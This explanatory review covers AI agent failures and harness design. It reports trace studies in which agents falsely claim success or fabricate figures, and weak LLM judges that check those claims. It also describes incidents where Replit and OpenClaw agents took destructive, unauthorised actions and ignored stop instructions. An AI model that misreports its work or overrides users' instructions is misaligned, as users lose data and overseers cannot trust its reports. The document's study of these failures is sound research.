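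Turning a lesson into code can make it more reliable. *EMHO* compares a version that could only revise written guidance with one that could change the whole harness. On the practice episodes, the average gains in navigation were 6.7 points for the guidance-only version and 12.7 for the whole-harness version. In manipulation, they were 10.5 and 20.3 points. A model instructed not to repeat a failed action still has to detect that it is doing so, whereas a program can detect the repetition and put a warning in the next prompt.

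Code can also protect against a mistaken lesson. If an agent has noted that the export service is reliable, each later run that skips the row count will seem to confirm the note, but a harness that counts rows automatically will still catch a partial copy.

### Why the best record depends on the decision

The apparent conflict between the button and harness experiments comes from a difference in what the model has to decide. In the button problem, the options are fixed and the model only has to find which one gives the highest average reward. The researchers know in advance that counts and averages are enough for this, and a program can compute them exactly. In the harness problem, the proposer has to find a cause that nobody has listed. A summary written before anyone knows the cause may leave out the one event that would reveal it.

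An agent that takes over another's interrupted task may face both kinds of decision. In the customer export, it can use the count of 3,100 and the job number to work out where to resume. To avoid stopping at the same malformed record, it also needs the error message or a way to find it. A short handover note that links to the full log would be enough for both decisions, provided the new agent opens the log when it needs to.

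This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiments differ in other ways. GPT-4 had the whole history in its prompt, while Claude Opus 4.6 could search files. Code computed the summaries in the button problem, but a language model wrote those in *Meta-Harness*. Claude Opus 4.6 is also much newer than GPT-4, so it might be better at using raw records.

A direct test would give the same model the same records and change only the decision it has to make. Suppose researchers log 200 runs of two export tools, each with a fixed failure rate. They then ask some agents to choose a tool for the next job and others to repair the less reliable tool. For each decision, some agents get success counts, some get a summary written by a model, and others get files of the full traces. The researchers would repeat every combination many times from the start, with the same token limit.

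If the explanation is right, counts should work about as well as traces for choosing a tool, but much worse for repairing one. If traces work better for both, the strength of the model or its ability to search files is probably more important. The researchers could also add a summary written after the summariser is told what the agent must decide. If that summary supports repairs as well as the traces do, the problem with ordinary summaries is that they are written without information about what the reader will need.

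## Trace studies and incident reports from agents in use

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the fault or the feedback the agent received. Other researchers have read traces of runs without planted faults. In the largest of these collections, agents claimed success in more than a third of their failed runs. These traces all come from benchmarks. The main evidence on failures involving real files and email is a few public incidents whose causes are less certain than the press coverage suggests.

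### Claims of success after a failed task

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 traces from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a customer service benchmark. A simulated customer makes a request, and the agent uses tools to change bookings, process returns or fix phone problems. Afterwards, a program compares the final state of the system with the correct one, and the run fails if they differ.

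Advani defines false success as a claim of completion that the final state contradicts. For example, an agent tells a customer that it has refunded $686, but the database contains no refund. To find such cases, a program searched the agent's last message in each failed run. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been" counted as a claim of success, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counted as an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, were classed as ambiguous. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

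| Type of task | Runs | Failed runs | False success, as share of failures | False success, as share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 6% |

The percentages in the last column are more relevant to a customer, who doesn't know which runs have failed. If every successful airline and retail run also ended with a claim of success, about 12% of all claims of success in those runs would be false.

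Some of these claims may have been partly true. An agent that cancels the right order but refunds the wrong card fails the task, yet it can truthfully write that the order "has been cancelled". A person who read a sample of full traces agreed with 92 of 100 false-success labels, so the search phrases seem to work fairly well. But the paper doesn't report how often the agent had carried out the action incorrectly.

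The share of failures that ended in false success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The two Claude models, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, were at about 30% to 35%. Qwen's false successes tended to contain written reasoning about why the action should have worked instead of a check of whether it had. Kaynar and colleagues found that written reasoning reduced fabrication after planted faults, but evidently it doesn't guarantee that an agent will check its work.

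The rate may be low in telecom because the simulated customer can check the state independently, and so could contradict an agent that falsely claims to have fixed the phone. Advani treats this only as a hypothesis, because telecom is the only set of tasks of this kind and it also differs from the others in other ways.

### Success recorded in a database

Advani found a similar problem in AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents work with email, payment, music and shopping apps. These agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so nobody has to interpret their wording. Advani analysed two agent designs that sometimes recorded a failure, and left out two others that recorded success whenever they finished. The analysed agents ran on older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

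Of 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, 1,425 (76%) were recorded as successes. In the published counts, these two designs recorded success 2,014 times in total, so about 71% of their reports of success were false.

Misleading feedback probably wasn't the main cause of the false successes. They typically contained many calls that read data and few that changed anything, whereas the failures the agent reported often contained repeated attempts to make a change. An agent that never submits an order receives no confirmation that it could misread, so it has either stopped too early or missed part of the request. False successes also made up a larger share of failures with a recorded status on easy tasks (88%) than on the hardest ones (70%).

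### Can another model spot the false claims?

Companies often use a second language model to judge an agent's traces. Advani tested how well five such judges separated false successes from real ones on tau2-bench, using AUROC. This is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score, 0.64, when it was not shown the agent's last message. It scored 0.63 when given the full task specification, which the agent didn't have.

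A simple classifier trained on words and word pairs reached about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. But it relied on the vocabulary of each business. When it was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, it averaged less than 0.70, not much better than the best judge.

Two of the paper's other comparisons are unfair to the judges. Advani reports that if people review the most suspicious 10% of traces, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%. But false successes seem to have made up nearly half of the judge's sample and only about 7% of the classifier's. Even a perfect judge could have found only about a fifth of the false successes in its sample by selecting 10% of the traces.

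In the AppWorld comparison, the judges had to decide whether the agent had completed its task, but all 200 runs in their sample had failed. A judge that correctly rejected every run with equal confidence would score 0.5, so the best judge's score of 0.54 is not evidence of poor judgement. The tau2-bench results still suggest that reading a trace is a weak substitute for checking the database.

### Empty results and repeated errors

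Traces can also show how an agent got from a tool result to a wrong answer. Roig (2025) analysed 900 traces by hand in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*. The traces cover ten kinds of task involving files, spreadsheets and databases, with 30 runs per task for each of three open models: Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1.

In one database task, Granite had to count orders from a particular region. It guessed that the database used the code "SW", but no such code existed, so its query returned 0. Granite reported the 0 without checking it. The tool had returned the correct result for that query, which shows that a silent failure can begin with the agent's own mistake.

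DeepSeek was more likely to investigate a result of 0. In a simpler database task, it looked up the valid region codes before filtering in 27 of 30 runs and answered correctly in all 30. In the harder six-question task, it succeeded in only 14 of 30 runs. After getting a 0, it sometimes looked up the valid values for one column but not for another with the same problem. An agent can't reject every 0, because 0 was the right answer in some versions of the task.

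When a requested company wasn't in the database, DeepSeek also sometimes reported figures for one with a similar name. Its success rate rose from 53% to 88% in a version of the task that advised it to examine the database's structure first and to answer 0 if the company was missing. Because the advice gave away the answer for missing companies, the gain doesn't show how much the extra checking helped.

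Agents didn't always recover from clear errors. In one run, Granite left a closing bracket out of a tool call. The harness rejected the call as invalid and requested better formatting, but Granite failed to fix it in 19 further attempts. The error message didn't identify the missing bracket; doing so might have helped. In another run, Granite's code kept failing, so it ran a one-line test to confirm that the tool worked. It then reported a regional total of 191.34, the sum of two numbers it had typed into its failed code.

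Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, whose benchmark supplied the traces, and developed the error categories while reading them. The paper counts successes on each task but mostly doesn't count how often each error occurred. The examples help explain what went wrong in these models, none of which is among the strongest of late 2026.

A wider review adds little about returned results. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, grouped the errors described in 27 papers into six clusters, none specifically about how agents use feedback. One of the papers does list misinterpreted tool output as a separate type of error. Another found that in long coding conversations, agents increasingly reread files and repeated calls that had already failed. The review also describes a "no-recovery bottleneck", in which an agent can't detect and undo an early mistake and so builds on it. Albayaydh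 and colleagues didn't recheck the papers' figures, and the number of papers describing an error doesn't indicate how often it happens.

### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security firm Cyware, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. He asked it to move his coding experiments into a new folder, according to a Mashable report quoted on Slashdot. The table separates what Gupta observed from what the agent told him.

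| Step | Reported event | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gupta asked the agent to move the files to a new folder | Gupta |
| 2 | The command to create the folder "likely failed silently" | The agent |
| 3 | The agent ran commands to move the files and took them to be successful | The agent |
| 4 | Gupta looked on his desktop for the new folder and couldn't find it | Gupta |
| 5 | After several failed searches, the agent wrote that the project folder was empty and that it had lost the data | Gupta, quoting the agent |

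If the agent's explanation is right, listing the contents of the new folder before moving anything would have revealed the problem. When the destination folder doesn't exist, some commands rename the file to the folder's name instead of moving it into a folder. Each further file can then overwrite the previous one, leaving only the last. It isn't clear that this happened here. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* describes the files as permanently deleted, while the agent wrote only that they had gone to "an unknown location".

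The agent's explanation is weak evidence. A language model asked to explain a failure rereads its history and writes a plausible account, and this agent's use of "likely" suggests it was guessing. In a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces, one commenter argued that such answers only imitate how a person might explain a mistake. Another replied that they can still be useful because the model can read a long history quickly and point out what to check. On that view, the explanation is a reason to examine the folder command but doesn't establish that the command failed.

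A log of the session would be much better evidence than the agent's explanation. The AI Incident Database links to what it calls a purported record of the full session, which accompanies Gupta's bug report. The crucial detail is what the folder command returned. If it returned an error, the agent overlooked it, and better tool output might not have helped. If it returned nothing, or a normal-looking result, the agent lacked the information it needed. The agent's word "silently" implies the second case, but that word is part of the explanation in doubt.

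Roig's simplest task resembles this situation. Agents had to create files in a folder that didn't exist, and the tool returned an error if they tried to write there before creating it. DeepSeek V3.1 completed the task in all 30 runs. It sometimes made that mistake, but then created the folder and continued. This suggests that a clear error can be enough for an agent to recover, although the model and tools were different.

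The agent also wrote that security rules prevented it from searching outside the project folder. If so, it could send files to a place it wasn't allowed to inspect. Such a restriction protects the user's other files but also prevents the agent from checking its own work.

Another incident from the same month is less relevant. Mashable's report, *Google Gemini deletes user’s code* (2025), also covers a Replit agent that wiped a company's database. Replit's chief executive apologised for the incident. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent ran destructive commands without authorisation during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to make changes. This suggests that the agent broke an instruction, not that a tool result misled it.

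### OpenClaw and the deleted emails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, reported that an agent running on the open-source platform OpenClaw had deleted emails from her inbox without permission. The same procedure had worked on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

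| Time | Reported event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Yue asked for suggestions on what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to" | Yue's account |
| Later | The size of the inbox triggered compaction, and the agent lost this instruction | Yue's explanation |
| 6:00 pm | Yue asked the agent to describe what it was doing | Screenshot |
| 6:01 to 6:03 pm | Yue sent three messages to stop, but the agent kept running commands, one of them with a note to keep going until it had cleared everything old | Screenshot |
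| Afterwards | Yue ran to the computer that hosted the agent and stopped it there | Yue's account |

Willison (2026) quotes Yue's explanation and describes the screenshot. Accounts of the damage differ. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while The Daily Star reports that it deleted or archived hundreds. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails.

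If Yue is right about the cause, the agent no longer had her instruction not to act, and restoring it after compaction might have prevented the deletions. Confirming this would require reading the summary that replaced the history. CoClaw, an unofficial OpenClaw community site, notes that the published evidence doesn't independently confirm that compaction was to blame. Yue herself was unsure about part of the cause. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she says she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files beforehand but might have missed something.

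Her explanation is plausible, though. Wang and colleagues imitated the incident, using a summarising prompt chosen to match it, and in nearly all the sessions with deletions, the summary had lost the constraint. That doesn't confirm what happened to Yue, whose agent may have used a different model.

Compaction also can't fully explain why the agent didn't stop when she told it to, since she sent those messages after the deletions had begun. The harness may have held them until the agent finished its current work, which would make this a case of delayed feedback. Or the model may have received them and carried on. The screenshot shows that commands continued after she sent the messages, but not whether the model had received them by then. The two problems would need different fixes, and a better summary wouldn't solve either.

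TechBriefly reports that the agent later admitted violating Yue's instructions and saved a new rule in its memory against making bulk changes to email without explicit approval. Like Gemini's admission, this one doesn't reveal the cause. The new rule could help in later sessions, but only if the harness puts it back into the agent's context each time. By Yue's account, the agent lost the original instruction even though it was also clear.

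### What the incidents can and can't establish

Both incidents are evidence that agents can cause this kind of loss outside a laboratory, with files and emails that people wanted to keep. The evidence for the role of feedback is less direct, and comes mainly from the agent's explanation in Gupta's case and the user's explanation in Yue's.

Most of the reports draw on the same few posts, so widespread coverage doesn't make these explanations more certain. Ten articles that repeat Yue's explanation provide no more evidence about compaction than one does. The incident databases also draw on public reports. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), for instance, uses an AI-generated summary.

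The two cases also give no failure rate, since neither report includes the number of sessions that went well. A mistake is also more likely to be publicised when it affects the inbox of Meta's director of alignment than when it affects someone else's. The audits of real coding sessions and real APIs count failures more systematically, but they don't measure how often agents lose people's data.

A single incident also can't establish that a different design would have prevented it. If the harness had repeated Yue's instruction after compaction, the change might have saved her emails or made no difference. In Wang and colleagues' imitation of the incident, repeating the instruction made deletions less common but didn't stop them. Only repeated runs under similar conditions could show how likely each outcome was.
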